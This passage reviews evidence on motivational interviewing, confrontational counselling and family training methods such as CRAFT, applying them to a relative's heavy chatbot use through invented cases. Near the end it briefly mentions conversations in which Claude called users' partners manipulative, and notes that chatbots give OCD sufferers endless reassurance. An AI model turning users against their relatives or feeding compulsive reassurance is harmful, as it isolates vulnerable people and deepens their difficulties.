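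Moving to a plan too early can weaken a client's commitment to change. Miller and his colleagues ran a trial with drug users in which Miller's manual instructed counsellors to present test results and agree a plan within one session. About 72% of the clients did well afterwards, and their commitment had grown steadily as they talked. Among the others, commitment dropped when the counsellor presented the results, recovered, and dropped again when the counsellor asked for a plan. The clients who did badly included the 11% who claimed to be abstinent but whose urine tests showed otherwise.

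### One conversation in two styles

In this invented conversation, a counsellor talks with a fifty-year-old plumber who drinks five pints most nights and came because his wife persuaded him to.

The confronting counsellor opens with a *label*: "Five pints a night makes you an alcoholic, and you need to face that." The plumber answers with *sustain talk*: "I've never missed a day's work." The counsellor makes an *accusation*, "That's denial," and gets more *sustain talk*: "My dad drank twice that and lived to eighty." Next comes a *warning*: "Carry on and you'll lose your wife." The plumber says, with some anger, that that's up to her, which is *sustain talk* again. He has now defended his drinking three times without mentioning any harm it does him.

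The MI counsellor starts with an *open question*: "What did you make of her asking you to come?" The plumber says, "She fusses. I've never missed a day's work." This is the same *sustain talk* as before, but this counsellor responds with a *reflection*: "You've kept the drinking away from the job." He agrees, but adds that he's no use to anyone at weekends. That is *change talk*, so the counsellor asks what happens at weekends, another *open question*. He says he used to take his daughter swimming on Saturday mornings and now he can't face it (*change talk*).

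The counsellor tells the plumber that it can't have been easy to come today when he didn't want to, which is an *affirmation*. The counsellor then gives a *summary* that ends with a question: "So work is fine, and you think your wife worries too much, but you miss those Saturdays. What would you like to do about that?" The plumber says he supposes he could leave it out on Fridays, which is *change talk* close to a commitment. The counsellor turns to *planning* only then, by asking what would make the first Friday easier.

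The MI counsellor never tells the plumber that his drinking is harmless, but still steers him by choosing which part of each answer to respond to. A real plumber might have said that nothing much happens at weekends, and the counsellor would have had to try again.

### The 1993 trial

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared the two styles directly in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They offered a two-session check-up to 42 problem drinkers (24 men and 18 women) and randomly assigned each to a confronting style, a listening style or a waiting list. In the check-up, clients learned how their results compared with other people's, so they heard much the same unwelcome news in either style. The same counsellors used both styles. When confronting, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change, and challenged resistance as it came up. When listening, they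 reflected what clients said and drew out the clients' own concerns.

A counsellor told to confront may go easy on a likeable client, and one told to listen may start to argue, so the researchers coded audiotapes of the sessions, classifying what the counsellors did and how the clients responded. The tapes confirmed that the two styles differed. Clients of listening counsellors voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance, a category that then included sustain talk. Because clients were randomly assigned to a style, this is good evidence that a counsellor's manner affects how much a client resists during the session. Miller and Rose also cite an earlier study by Patterson and Forgatch, in which clients' resistance rose and fell within a single session as the clinician switched between directing and reflecting.

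The results for drinking are less clear. People who had the check-up at once cut down more than people on the waiting list. Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year. But the effect on drinking did not differ significantly between the two styles. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) gives the reductions as 69% with listening counsellors and 41% with confronting ones. With 42 people split into three groups, that difference could easily be due to chance.

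The result people usually quote is that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65). A correlation of that size would account for about 42% of the differences in drinking, which is a remarkable amount for one feature of two conversations. But even if the calculation included all 42 drinkers, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.43 and 0.80. Confronting was also the only coded counsellor behaviour that stood out, and picking the best predictor after the fact tends to exaggerate its strength.

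The correlation may also arise partly from clients' effect on their counsellors. Counsellors using the confronting style were told to challenge resistance, so the clients who resisted most would have been confronted most. A man who has no intention of cutting down will probably argue more, get challenged more, and drink more the following year, even if the challenges have no effect on his drinking. Clients' resistance did predict heavier drinking a year later, which fits this explanation and the idea that confrontation does harm equally well.

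### Four decades of confrontational treatment

White and Miller concluded that four decades of research had produced no clinical trial showing that confrontational counselling works. Near Bergen, in Norway, 46 patients with alcohol problems received either ordinary treatment or ordinary treatment plus an intensive encounter group, and six months later their drinking did not differ significantly. In a Canadian study of 100 offenders with drink or drug problems, those given eight weeks of confrontational group therapy did no better than those given the usual prison programme.

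Some trials suggest that confrontation does harm. In one, clients dropped out of a confrontational group four times as often as out of a behavioural one. In another, therapists filmed drinkers who were drunk and made them watch the film when sober, and 56% dropped out, compared with 10% of a control group. The Canadian offenders with low self-esteem reoffended more if they had been through the confrontational groups. American judges randomly sent some drunk drivers to hear from people whose lives a drunk driver had wrecked. This made no difference to reoffending among first offenders, but repeat offenders who attended were more likely to offend again. Interviewed as they left, the drivers generally said they felt ashamed and humiliated.

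White and Miller also suggest why counsellors kept confronting people for so long. People tend to get defensive when accused, so a counsellor who expects denial will see it in almost every client and conclude that the next one needs firmer handling.

The verdict needs some qualification. Miller invented the main alternative to confrontation, so he was not a neutral judge. Several of the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit, and some compared confrontation only with another treatment, so equal results might mean that both worked or that neither did. White and Miller discuss one exception, a Romanian trial in which patients who watched videos of their own delirium tremens while a doctor explained the symptoms relapsed less often. However, the lead researcher both delivered the treatment and collected the results, knowing who had received it. White and Miller also doubt that such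 a gentle procedure counts as confrontation.

The trials mostly tested organised programmes, some of them brutal. A woman who calmly tells her brother, once, that she thinks he is losing his job because of his chatbot is doing something very different. White and Miller's review gives good reason not to shame or berate him, but it offers little guidance on whether she should speak plainly.

### Plain talk about harm

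Polcin (2006), in *Reexamining confrontation and motivational interviewing*, argues that the reaction against harsh counselling went too far. Because motivational interviewing (MI) developed in opposition to confrontation, many practitioners learned to be warm and understanding but neglected the part of the method that pushes clients towards change. Polcin proposes defining confrontation as talk about the harm that a person's drinking or drug use may do to them, and argues that research supports confrontation in this sense and that it belongs in MI.

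Confrontation of this kind does not require the client to admit anything or promise to stop, so a counsellor can use it and still accept that the client may carry on. The disagreement with White and Miller is therefore narrower than it first appears. They also want clients to face their situation, but they object to trying to force them to. They cite evidence that heavy drinkers cut down after receiving a letter comparing their intake with other people's, without meeting a counsellor.

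The 1993 trial offers Polcin some support, since both groups heard the facts about their drinking. But in the trial with drug users, some clients' commitment fell when they heard their test results, which suggests that timing matters. The counsellor could wait until the plumber has mentioned the swimming and then ask, "Would you like to hear what five pints a night does to people's sleep?" He can say no, but if he says yes, he will hear a plain fact about harm that is related to something he has already complained about.

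### What clients' words predict

If MI works as its inventor supposed, skilful counselling should lead to more change talk and less sustain talk, which should in turn change behaviour. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, checked each step by pooling 36 studies with 3,025 participants, mostly drinkers and drug users. MI skills such as reflections and open questions correlated with more change talk (r = 0.55), but also with more sustain talk (r = 0.40). Longer sessions contain more of all three, which probably explains part of this. Confrontation, warnings and unasked-for advice correlated with somewhat more sustain talk (r = 0.16) and had no clear association with change talk.

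Change talk alone did not predict later behaviour, with a correlation of almost exactly zero. Sustain talk weakly predicted worse outcomes (r = 0.19, which explains less than 4% of the differences in outcomes between people). People did slightly better when change talk made up a larger share of the two combined.

*Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* (Singla, Hollon and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in Goa, India, among 50 men who drank harmfully and saw counsellors with no previous mental health experience. The researchers rated the counsellors' skill in the first session and the men's sustain talk and change talk in the second, then measured the men's drinking three months after they joined the trial. Sustain talk predicted heavier drinking, but change talk didn't predict drinking. Clients of counsellors with better general skills, such as warmth and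 empathy, voiced less sustain talk and later drank less. The later drinking can't have caused the earlier talk, but the men who defended their drinking may already have meant to continue.

Perhaps change talk predicts so little because it is easy to produce. A polite client will offer some when a counsellor asks for it, and a husband will to end an argument. What people say may also only reflect a decision they have already made in private, a possibility Miller and Rose accept. They doubt that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would do much good. In some studies, growing commitment over the session predicted outcomes better than general remarks about wanting or needing to change. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, likewise conclude that the different kinds of change talk and sustain talk are not equally informative.

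Evidence on whether a counsellor's empathy improves outcomes is mixed. In Miller's early study of nine counsellors, every client of the counsellor ranked most empathic improved, compared with 25% of clients of the one ranked least empathic. When Magill, Apodaca and colleagues pooled the later studies, they found no clear link between empathy and outcomes. But most counsellors in those studies scored well on empathy, averaging 4.3 out of 5, so there were few low scorers to compare them with. Manner may also matter more for some clients than for others. Miller and Rose cite a study in which clients prone to anger and reactance did badly with clinicians who departed from the spirit of motivational interviewing.

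### How much motivational interviewing helps

The best summary of MI's results is Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs* (Schwenker et al., 2023), which reviewed 93 trials with 22,776 participants. The figures below show differences in substance use in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring MI. A difference of 0.20 would mean that the average person who had MI did better than about 58% of the comparison group. An asterisk marks results too uncertain to distinguish from no difference.

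| MI compared with | Straight after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* | Low or very low |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* | Low or very low |
| Assessment and feedback | Not measured | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 | Low, later moderate |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* | Low |

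MI seems to work better than no treatment for a while, and about as well as other treatments. Its small advantage over assessment and feedback is the most relevant result here, because those comparison groups got information and a chance to ask questions but no counselling. This suggests that a conversation adds something to information alone, at least over months. MI is supposed to work by increasing motivation, but Schwenker and colleagues found no clear effect on people's readiness to change in the few trials that measured it. They judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, a review of reviews covering many kinds of behaviour, found moderate-quality evidence that MI helped in only 11 of 155 comparisons, mostly for less than six months.

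White and Miller criticized confrontation for doing no better than other treatments, but MI does no better either. The case for MI over harsh confrontation therefore depends mainly on the dropouts and other harms in the confrontational trials, and on MI's lower cost. In Project MATCH, an American trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions of an MI-based treatment did about as well over three years as twelve sessions of either of two other therapies.

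Much of what people call motivational interviewing may be something else. Miller and Rose report that clinicians left a workshop convinced they had learned it, but recordings of their sessions showed only modest changes, and their clients talked much as before. Feedback and coaching afterwards did improve their skills. This also matters for relatives, who may pick up some of these techniques from a book or a course.

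### Trials with gamblers and gamers

Gambling and gaming are closer to heavy chatbot use than drinking is, and MI has had some success with gamblers. *Brief interventions for problem gambling* describes a trial by Diskin and Hodgins in which people with moderate to severe problems had either one MI session or only an assessment. Twelve months later, those who had MI gambled less often, spent less and felt less distressed. In a trial by Petry and colleagues, however, a single session of brief advice beat assessment alone, while a single session of MI-based therapy showed no clear benefit. According to *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, a review by Yakovenko and colleagues found that MI reduced gambling frequency for up to a year, but reduced spending only immediately after treatment.

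In *Betting on Change* (2025), a therapy that combined motivational interviewing (MI) with cognitive behavioural techniques kept more people in treatment than a referral to Gamblers Anonymous did, and led to a larger drop in the money they gambled. It also made gambling problems less severe among people who started with little readiness to change, while the referral did not. MI is meant for such people, but the trial can't show which part of the therapy helped them.

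Most of these results depend on what gamblers say about themselves. One trial avoided that problem by using a gambling company's records. It took the top 0.5% of customers by yearly spending and randomly assigned them to a phone call with personal feedback, a letter, or no contact. Over twelve weeks, expected losses, calculated from the bets people placed, fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% with no contact. A live conversation seems to have reduced expected losses more than the same kind of information on paper. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports that after Sweden's state-owned operator tried motivational calls, 10% of the customers it reached set limits on their gambling, against 5% of those it failed to reach. But people who answer a call from a gambling company may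 differ from people who don't.

The most striking result for gaming comes from a school in Turkey. Seyhan Şahin and Ayaz-Alkaya (2026), in *The effect of motivational interviewing on internet addiction and digital game addiction*, randomly assigned 90 pupils aged 14 and 15 to MI or no intervention. All had scored as addicted on a gaming questionnaire. The MI pupils met in groups of five for a preparatory session and five weekly sessions of about 40 minutes. They described their habits, then discussed their mixed feelings, made explicit agreements to change, and prepared for situations that might set them back. On a scale from 7 to 35, their average gaming score fell from 31.7 to 20.6, and it was 18.6 six months later. The other pupils' average stayed at about 32.

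This result is too good to take at face value. The groups differed by nearly four standard deviations, about eight times the largest difference in the Cochrane review. The pupils reported their own gaming to the school's guidance teacher after making agreements to cut down, so some may have concealed how much they still played. Unlike the pupils who got nothing, the MI group also had weekly attention from a friendly adult and four classmates, which might have helped regardless of what the adult said. And since the school did not allow recordings, nobody can check how closely the sessions followed MI. The trial does show that teenagers who aren't looking for help will attend sessions like these, since only one of the 45 in the MI group left.

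### What clinicians ask about chatbots

No trial of MI for heavy chatbot use has yet reported results, but the Boston psychiatrist John Torous and his team have asked more than 100 mental health clinicians how they would respond to a short case, which he describes in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*. A man in treatment for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) has stopped going to a weekly support group that used to help him. He now talks to a chatbot for several hours each night and says, "It understands me better than anyone."

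Most clinicians who wrote about an imagined male patient began with curiosity rather than argument. But according to Torous, their curiosity was unfocused, and many didn't ask basic questions about how much he used the chatbot and when. Polcin made a similar complaint about motivational interviewing twenty years ago, when counsellors learned to listen kindly but forgot to guide the conversation. Torous gives no percentages, and clinicians may behave differently with a real patient.

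Torous and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask about five things: how often, how long and at what time of day the person uses the chatbot; what they talk about, and whether they keep returning to the same topics; what they get from it and how they feel afterwards; whether it is replacing something that used to help; and which chatbot it is, and whether they would share a transcript. These questions came from discussion among clinicians, and nobody has tested whether asking them helps patients. The group also found that patients seldom bring up their chatbot use themselves, so the clinician usually has to ask.

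The question about replacement matters most for this man because he has already given up the support group. If a clinician tells him that a chatbot can't understand anyone, he will probably defend it. A clinician using MI might say, "You feel understood there in a way you didn't in the group," and then ask what, if anything, he misses about the group. His OCD is another reason to ask what he talks about with the chatbot. People with OCD often seek reassurance about their fears, which calms them briefly but can strengthen the OCD cycle over time, and a chatbot will give reassurance at any hour. If he agrees that he asks it the same thing every night, the clinician could ask whether he would like to hear how reassurance affects OCD. Sharing a transcript is a bigger request, and he may well refuse, but he can still answer the other questions.

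## What relatives can do: confrontation meetings and family training

The man in the case Torous put to clinicians was already in treatment, so someone with training could ask him about his chatbot. Most people whose habits worry their families have nobody like that. According to Psychiatric Times' *Enlisting Family Members to Address Treatment Refusal in Substance Abusers*, only about 6% of people with an alcohol disorder start treatment in a given year. For the rest, the subject usually comes up at home, if at all. The person who raises it is a parent, partner, sibling or friend who has no training, may be angry or frightened, and often lives with the person they are worried about.

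Relatives of drinkers can choose between three well-known approaches. They can confront the drinker together (the Johnson intervention), step back and look after themselves (Al-Anon), or learn to change how they respond at home (CRAFT). Nobody has tested any of the three with the families of heavy chatbot users.

### The Johnson intervention

The *Johnson intervention* is a family meeting that Vernon Johnson introduced in the 1970s. A relative first goes to a counsellor, usually because the drinker has refused help, and the two of them decide who else should take part. The counsellor coaches each person to describe what the drinking has done to them, and the group rehearses. Then they meet the drinker without warning. Each person speaks, and together they ask the drinker to accept treatment. Sometimes they also say what they will do if the drinker refuses, such as a wife saying she will move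 out.

The method became famous in 1978, when Betty Ford, the former First Lady, entered treatment after a meeting her daughter organised. White and Miller describe how a small industry then grew around the method.

When the meeting takes place, it seems to get people to start treatment. *A comparison of the Johnson Intervention with four other methods of referral* (1996) reviewed 331 past cases from one American treatment agency. People who had been through a Johnson intervention were more likely to start outpatient treatment than those who came under other kinds of coercion, those who came without any, and those whose families had held the meeting without rehearsal or without supervision. But the families were not randomly assigned to a method, and those who managed to organise a full meeting may have been more united to begin with.

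Starting treatment also doesn't guarantee recovery. *The Johnson Intervention and relapse during outpatient treatment* (1996), a follow-up analysis of 210 of the agency's cases, found relapse rates from 38% to 79% across the five routes into treatment. The Johnson group relapsed more than three of the other four groups, although the agency was good at keeping them in treatment afterwards. Perhaps people who give in to a group of relatives are less ready to change, or perhaps families only use this method in the worst cases.

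Some programmes keep the meeting as a last resort. In the ARISE method (Garrett, Landau-Stanton and colleagues, 1997), staff begin with the least demanding steps when a relative calls about someone who needs help. They move on only if those steps fail, and the third and final stage is a modified Johnson meeting.

### Al-Anon's detachment

Al-Anon is a free fellowship for relatives and friends of drinkers, based on the Twelve Steps of Alcoholics Anonymous. At meetings, newcomers listen to other members talk about living with a drinker, and they keep coming if it helps. Members learn "detachment with love", which Hazelden Betty Ford's *Alanon* explains as admitting that they did not cause the drinking and cannot control or cure it.

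A husband practicing detachment might stop phoning his wife's employer with excuses and stop doing things for her that she could do herself. He neither causes a crisis nor prevents one that is already coming. He puts his effort into his own life instead.

Al-Anon's statement of purpose, quoted in *How to Understand Al-Anon Detachment and Letting Go*, says that it "has but one purpose: to help families of alcoholics." Members may hope that the drinker will get help, but Al-Anon does not exist to bring that about. This matters when researchers score it by how many drinkers enter treatment.

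### How CRAFT works

*CRAFT* (Community Reinforcement and Family Training) teaches relatives to influence a person who refuses help. It grew out of a treatment for drinkers that the psychologist Nathan Azrin designed in the early 1970s, on the principle that people stop drinking when sober life becomes more rewarding. In CRAFT, the therapist never needs to meet the drinker. Meyers, Roozen and Smith (2011), in *The Community Reinforcement Approach*, emphasise that the programme influences drinkers gently through someone close to them, without pressuring them to attend treatment.

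The therapist asks about violence early on, because a drinker may become violent when a relative withdraws a comfort the drinker is used to. If there is a risk, they draw up a safety plan before the relative changes anything.

Next, the relative does what therapists call a functional analysis of the habit. They describe when and where the drinking happens, who is there, and what mood seems to come before it. They also work out what the drinker gets from it and what its downsides are. If a man drinks after work because people at the pub laugh with him about his boss, telling him to take up jogging is unlikely to help, because he needs another place to find that company.

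The relative then starts to reward the drinker for being sober with things they enjoy, such as a compliment, a small favour or an evening out, and stops when the drinking starts. Meyers and colleagues give the example of a wife who watches television with her husband every evening, usually after he has been drinking. At breakfast, she tells him that she loves these evenings but will now join him only when he hasn't had a drink, because she wants to support his sobriety. If he pours one, she politely excuses herself and leaves the room. She has to do this every time, or he will learn that she doesn't mean it.

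The relative also stops shielding the drinker from the natural consequences of drinking, when it is reasonable and safe to do so. Throughout, the therapist and the relative rehearse calm, positive ways of saying difficult things, because relatives are often furious after years of trouble.

The invitation to get help comes late in the programme and takes up little of it. The relative learns to spot a good moment, such as a morning when the drinker regrets the night before, and to have an appointment ready. CRAFT's developers warn in Psychiatric Times that a long waiting list would almost certainly ruin the effort.

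Relatives also set goals for their own lives. Meyers and colleagues describe a mother who has put off finishing her degree to look after a daughter who uses drugs. The therapist might help her enrol in one course and arrange for a neighbour to look in on the daughter while the mother is in class.

Relatives seem to value the communication training most. In *How concerned significant others experience Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)*, 11 Danish women described it as especially valuable, along with the work on rewards and a better understanding of alcohol problems. Not being judged also mattered a lot to them.

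### The trial that compared all three

*Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems* (Miller, 1999) reports the only direct comparison of the three approaches described here. The researchers recruited 130 relatives of drinkers who refused treatment and randomly assigned them to up to 12 hours of counselling in one of the approaches. The drinker entered treatment in 64% of the CRAFT families, 30% of the Johnson families and 13% of the Al-Anon families. Those who entered did so after an average of only four to six sessions with the relative.

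The Johnson figure includes the 70% of families who never held the meeting. Among those who did, 75% got the drinker into treatment. If the families were split equally among the three groups, each group had about 43. Roughly 13 Johnson families would then have held the meeting and ten would have succeeded, while about three of the other 30 drinkers would have entered treatment without one. White and Miller cite an earlier study in which 71% of families backed out.

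The 30% is how often it works to *offer* families a Johnson intervention, and is not a good measure of how well the meeting itself works. For a clinic deciding what to offer, 64% versus 30% is the right comparison, since an approach that most families abandon can't help them much. A family that is sure it would go through with the meeting might do better than 30%. But it can't count on 75%, because that figure is based on about 13 meetings, and the families who held them may have had reason to expect the person to agree.

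Backing out may also have been good judgement. A daughter who knows that her father walks out of arguments has reason to doubt that a surprise confrontation will go well. If she tells him he won't see his grandchildren until he gets help, and he refuses, she must either carry out the threat or show him that she didn't mean it.

The 13% figure for Al-Anon comes from counselling that encouraged relatives to join, and joining was never meant to get the drinker into treatment. The three groups improved by similar amounts on the relatives' own wellbeing and the quality of the relationship, so Al-Anon did as well as the others by its own standard. White and Miller add that the Johnson and Al-Anon groups did not differ significantly in how many drinkers entered treatment.

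One of the researchers, Robert Meyers, helped develop CRAFT, and another, William Miller, had spent years arguing against confrontation. Random assignment limits how much their preferences could affect the result, but therapists may still have delivered CRAFT with more conviction.

### Other trials in the United States and Europe

The next trials with drug users' families in the United States also favoured CRAFT. The European results have been less impressive. The main ones come from *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats* (Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues, 2022) and from a Swedish trial summarised in *Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support* (Siljeholm, Eckerström and colleagues, 2024).

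| Trial | Relatives who took part | Entered treatment with CRAFT | Entered treatment in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, drinkers | 130 | 64% | 30% (Johnson), 13% (Al-Anon) |
| United States, drug users | 32 | 64% | 17% (twelve-step meetings) |
| United States, drug users | Not given in the summary | 67% | 29% (Al-Anon or Nar-Anon counselling) |
| Denmark, drinkers | 249 | 29% at three months, 43% at six | 15% at three months, 32% at six (CRAFT book alone) |
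| Sweden, young adults using alcohol or drugs | 113 | 33% | 31% (structured counselling) |

In the Danish trial, Hellum and colleagues tested CRAFT in ordinary clinics by randomly assigning 18 public alcohol centres to offer relatives six group sessions, six individual sessions, or just a short self-help book. Regular staff with three days of CRAFT training ran the sessions. Group and individual sessions did equally well, and the drinker entered treatment about twice as often as with the book. However, the gap could easily be due to chance, since the trial was small: in the book group, five of 33 drinkers (15%) entered treatment. The results are compatible with the sessions being anywhere from slightly worse than the book to several times better.

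Only 60% of the relatives answered the three-month questionnaire. If every drinker whose relative dropped out stayed away from treatment, the share who entered treatment falls to about 17% with sessions and 8% with the book. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 60% and 40%, and for larger groups than they managed to recruit. A lack of available treatment can't explain the low rates, because Danish law guarantees drinkers free treatment within two weeks. Six sessions may be too few, since earlier trials usually offered twelve or more.

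In Sweden, parents of 18- to 24-year-olds received either CRAFT or a course of counselling, and the results were almost identical. The counselling also covered how parents responded to their child's drug use, so in both countries the comparison group got some advice on how to respond at home. Al-Anon and the Johnson intervention, which CRAFT clearly outperformed in the American trials, offer something quite different. It is still unclear whether the full programme works better than a good book or a sensible counsellor.

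Siljeholm and colleagues interviewed ten of the Swedish parents who had been through CRAFT. One said that earlier talks with their son had either turned into quarrels or left him standing there taking it, and that the sessions had given them "completely different tools." But parents found it hard to withdraw rewards when they feared their child's health would get worse. Some wanted more treatment to be available when their child finally agreed to it.

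Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues later analysed the Danish data in *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training* (2024). The odds of a drinker entering treatment were 2.29 times higher if the drinker knew that the relative was getting help. This may be because relatives who felt able to tell the drinker already got on better with them. The paper's text and table also disagree on whether 57% or 43% of relatives had done so. Still, the Danish therapists had the impression that telling the drinker added gentle pressure, so CRAFT may owe some of its success to a mild form of the pressure it is supposed to avoid.

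### CRAFT in gamblers' families

Gambling is a better guide to heavy chatbot use than drinking is, and CRAFT has done worse with gamblers at its main task, getting people into treatment. *The Development of an Internet-Based Treatment for Problem Gamblers* (Nilsson, Magnusson and colleagues, 2017) summarizes three trials in which CRAFT reduced the number of days people gambled but did not bring more of them into treatment.

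These trials mostly tested self-help materials. Vassallo, DeGiovanni and Montgomery (2023), in *The Efficacy of Psychosocial Interventions in Minimising the Harm*, list their designs. The largest, with 186 relatives, compared a CRAFT workbook, the workbook plus two phone calls from a counsellor, and an information package. Another, with 31 relatives, compared a workbook with an information package. Only the third, which also had 31 participants, offered a course of sessions with a therapist, which it compared with the workbook. The disappointing rates of entry into treatment may therefore be due to the self-help format as much as to the habit itself.

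The fall in gambling days is encouraging because relatives care more about the gambling than about clinic attendance. But only relatives took part in these trials, so the counts presumably depend on what they could see or what the gamblers told them. Someone who gambles on a phone can lower the count just by hiding the gambling, as the woman in the earlier example hid half her chatbot use.

Nilsson and colleagues point out that gambling leaves no physical signs, so a wife can hardly know when her husband is "sober" and when to reward him. Relatives of heavy chatbot users would have the same problem.

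### A worked case: four hours a night

This invented case applies CRAFT to heavy chatbot use, for which nobody has tested it. A 34-year-old payroll clerk moved in with his older sister after his divorce. He talks with a companion chatbot in his room from about nine until one every night, and he is often late for work. Until the spring, he played five-a-side football on Tuesdays and saw two friends from the team at weekends. His sister has told him twice that the chatbot isn't a real person, and both times he shut his door.

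She begins with the map. For two weeks she pays attention to his evenings, without searching his phone or listening at the door.

| What she asks herself | What she notices | What she makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| When does it start? | Straight after he has eaten alone | The empty hour after dinner may matter more than midnight |
| What sets it off? | He goes to his room earlier when his ex-wife has emailed about the flat | He may be using it to calm down |
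| What does he get from it? | He once said that it remembers what he tells it | He wants somebody to ask about his day |
| What does it cost him? | He hates being late, and still watches his old team's results | He has his own reasons to change something |
| When does he do without it? | When their cousin comes to stay | He likes company that doesn't question him |

Some of this is guesswork, because she can't see the conversations and the chatbot may be doing something for him that she hasn't thought of. If he is willing to talk about it later, she can ask him what he likes about the chatbot and correct her guesses.

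She picks Saturday breakfast for the first conversation, when he has slept, rather than 1 a.m., when she is cross. "I've missed you in the evenings," she says. "I went on at you about the chatbot, and I'm sorry. I've been getting some advice about how to worry less. Could I cook for us on Mondays and Thursdays, and then we watch something?" She makes one request that he can easily accept, and doesn't ask him to admit anything or stop using the chatbot. If he asks whether the advice is about the chatbot, she says it partly is.

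The dinners are the reward. They run from half past eight to around half past ten, which covers the time when he usually goes to his room, and they give him someone who asks about his day. Phones stay on the kitchen counter. If he fetches his and starts typing to the chatbot, she says cheerfully that they can finish the episode on Thursday, and goes to do something else. She also offers him a lift to football on Tuesdays. She can see whether he eats dinner without his phone and whether he plays football, so she doesn't have to work out when he is "sober". He may still chat from eleven until one, and for now she doesn't try to change that.

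The *agreed limit* starts with something he says himself. After a month he mentions that his manager has noticed the late starts. She asks whether he would like to try anything about the nights. He suggests stopping at midnight from Sunday to Thursday. She would have preferred eleven but accepts midnight, and they agree to try it for four weeks and then talk about how it went. He keeps track himself, without her checking.

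This copies a step from CRAFT's parent treatment, where the counsellor negotiates a trial period without drink. Miller, Meyers and Hiller-Sturmhöfel (1999), in *The Community-Reinforcement Approach*, cite research in which clients who had a choice about such a trial were more likely to abstain than clients who were given a firm instruction. A trial period can also show people how they have been depending on the habit. If the clerk lies awake for the first three nights, he may learn something his sister couldn't have told him, that he has been relying on the chatbot to get to sleep.

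That would also be a good moment for the *invitation*. When he complains that he can't switch off, she might ask whether he would talk to someone about his sleep, or about the divorce. She already has the name of a therapist who can see him that week. If he seemed deluded or talked of killing himself, she would need to act much faster.

Meanwhile she goes back to the choir she gave up to keep an eye on him. She does this for her own sake, but it also means he isn't living with someone whose evenings revolve around his phone.

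The plan may fail. Even in the Danish clinics, where relatives had professional help, most drinkers had not entered treatment after three months. If he turns down dinner, or comes twice and stops, she has to look at the map again and try something else. She should judge progress by whether he turns up to dinner, plays football and gets to work on time, not by how often she hears him typing, since he may just be typing more quietly.

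### Is patience "enabling"?

A brother-in-law might say of this arrangement that she is cooking dinner for a man who is wasting his life on a machine, and that he will never change while she makes him so comfortable. He would be accusing her of *enabling*, which means protecting someone from the results of a habit and so helping it continue. White and Miller trace the term to the same period as "tough love", the idea that families should hold drinkers to account and let them feel the consequences.

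CRAFT's developers agree that enabling is a problem. They teach relatives to notice which behavior a kindness rewards. A wife who routinely heats up dinner for a husband who comes home late and drunk is rewarding the drinking, even if she does it out of love. She would do better to eat with him when he is sober. Psychiatric Times gives the example of a relative who pays a drinker's bills to avoid late fees. Under CRAFT, she tells him in advance that she will gladly help with the bills when he is sober. If he is never sober, she leaves them unpaid, and he gets the late fee.

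By this standard the clerk's sister isn't enabling him when she cooks on Mondays, because he gets the meal and her company while he is away from the chatbot. She would be enabling him if she took a tray to his room at ten so he could keep chatting, phoned his manager to say he had a migraine, or paid for his subscription when he was short of money. She should stop all three, and tell him kindly beforehand. She also doesn't shield him from his manager's warning, because it is a natural consequence.

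A natural consequence is one that would happen if she did nothing. Changing the Wi-Fi password at eleven would be a penalty she invented, and he is an adult. Parents setting rules for a child are in a different position. CRAFT applies the rule against shielding people from consequences only "within reason", so she could help with the rent if he were about to lose his home.

The brother-in-law could reply that the clerk needs to feel worse before he will act, and people do sometimes change under pressure. *How a concerned family member, friend or member of the public* (Bond, Jorm and colleagues, 2016) lists pressure from family or friends among the stronger reasons gamblers gave for seeking treatment. But those gamblers did seek help, and the research leaves out everyone who responded to the same pressure by hiding. When Bond and colleagues asked 66 people with personal or professional experience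 of gambling problems what relatives should do, the panels endorsed approaching the person without judgement and supporting them even if they don't want to change. This is expert opinion, and the best test of results is still the 1999 trial, in which the patient approach brought twice as many drinkers into treatment as the offer of a confrontation.

Staying patient is a strain, and CRAFT's developers admit that relatives lose heart when they find they have to do all the hard work at first. Some researchers criticise the programme for concentrating on getting the drinker into treatment when it should give relatives unconditional support. The clerk's sister is entitled to decide that six months of this is enough and switch to something closer to Al-Anon's detachment. In the 1999 trial, relatives who took the Al-Anon approach improved about as much in how they felt as those who learned CRAFT.

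### What transfers badly to chatbots

Both CRAFT and the Johnson intervention aim to get someone into treatment, but hardly any treatments for heavy chatbot use exist. A sister who follows CRAFT can instead invite her brother to see someone about loneliness, insomnia or low mood, for which help is available. The Johnson intervention is harder to adapt because the family meets to demand that he accept a place in treatment. If there is no place to offer, they can only demand that he stop using the chatbot, and he would probably return to it right after the meeting.

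Withdrawing company is also riskier here than with drink. When a wife leaves the room because her husband has poured a whisky, he loses company that the whisky can't replace. If the clerk's sister leaves the room, he can turn to a chatbot that is available all night and never takes offence. With someone who has already pulled away from people, a relative probably has to rely mainly on rewards and should withdraw her company sparingly.

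The chatbot may also comment on what she said at breakfast. It might be hostile toward her, as in the conversations where Claude called users' partners manipulative, or it might encourage him to go to dinner. She can't control that, but she can say things that would still sound fair if he quoted them to the chatbot word for word.

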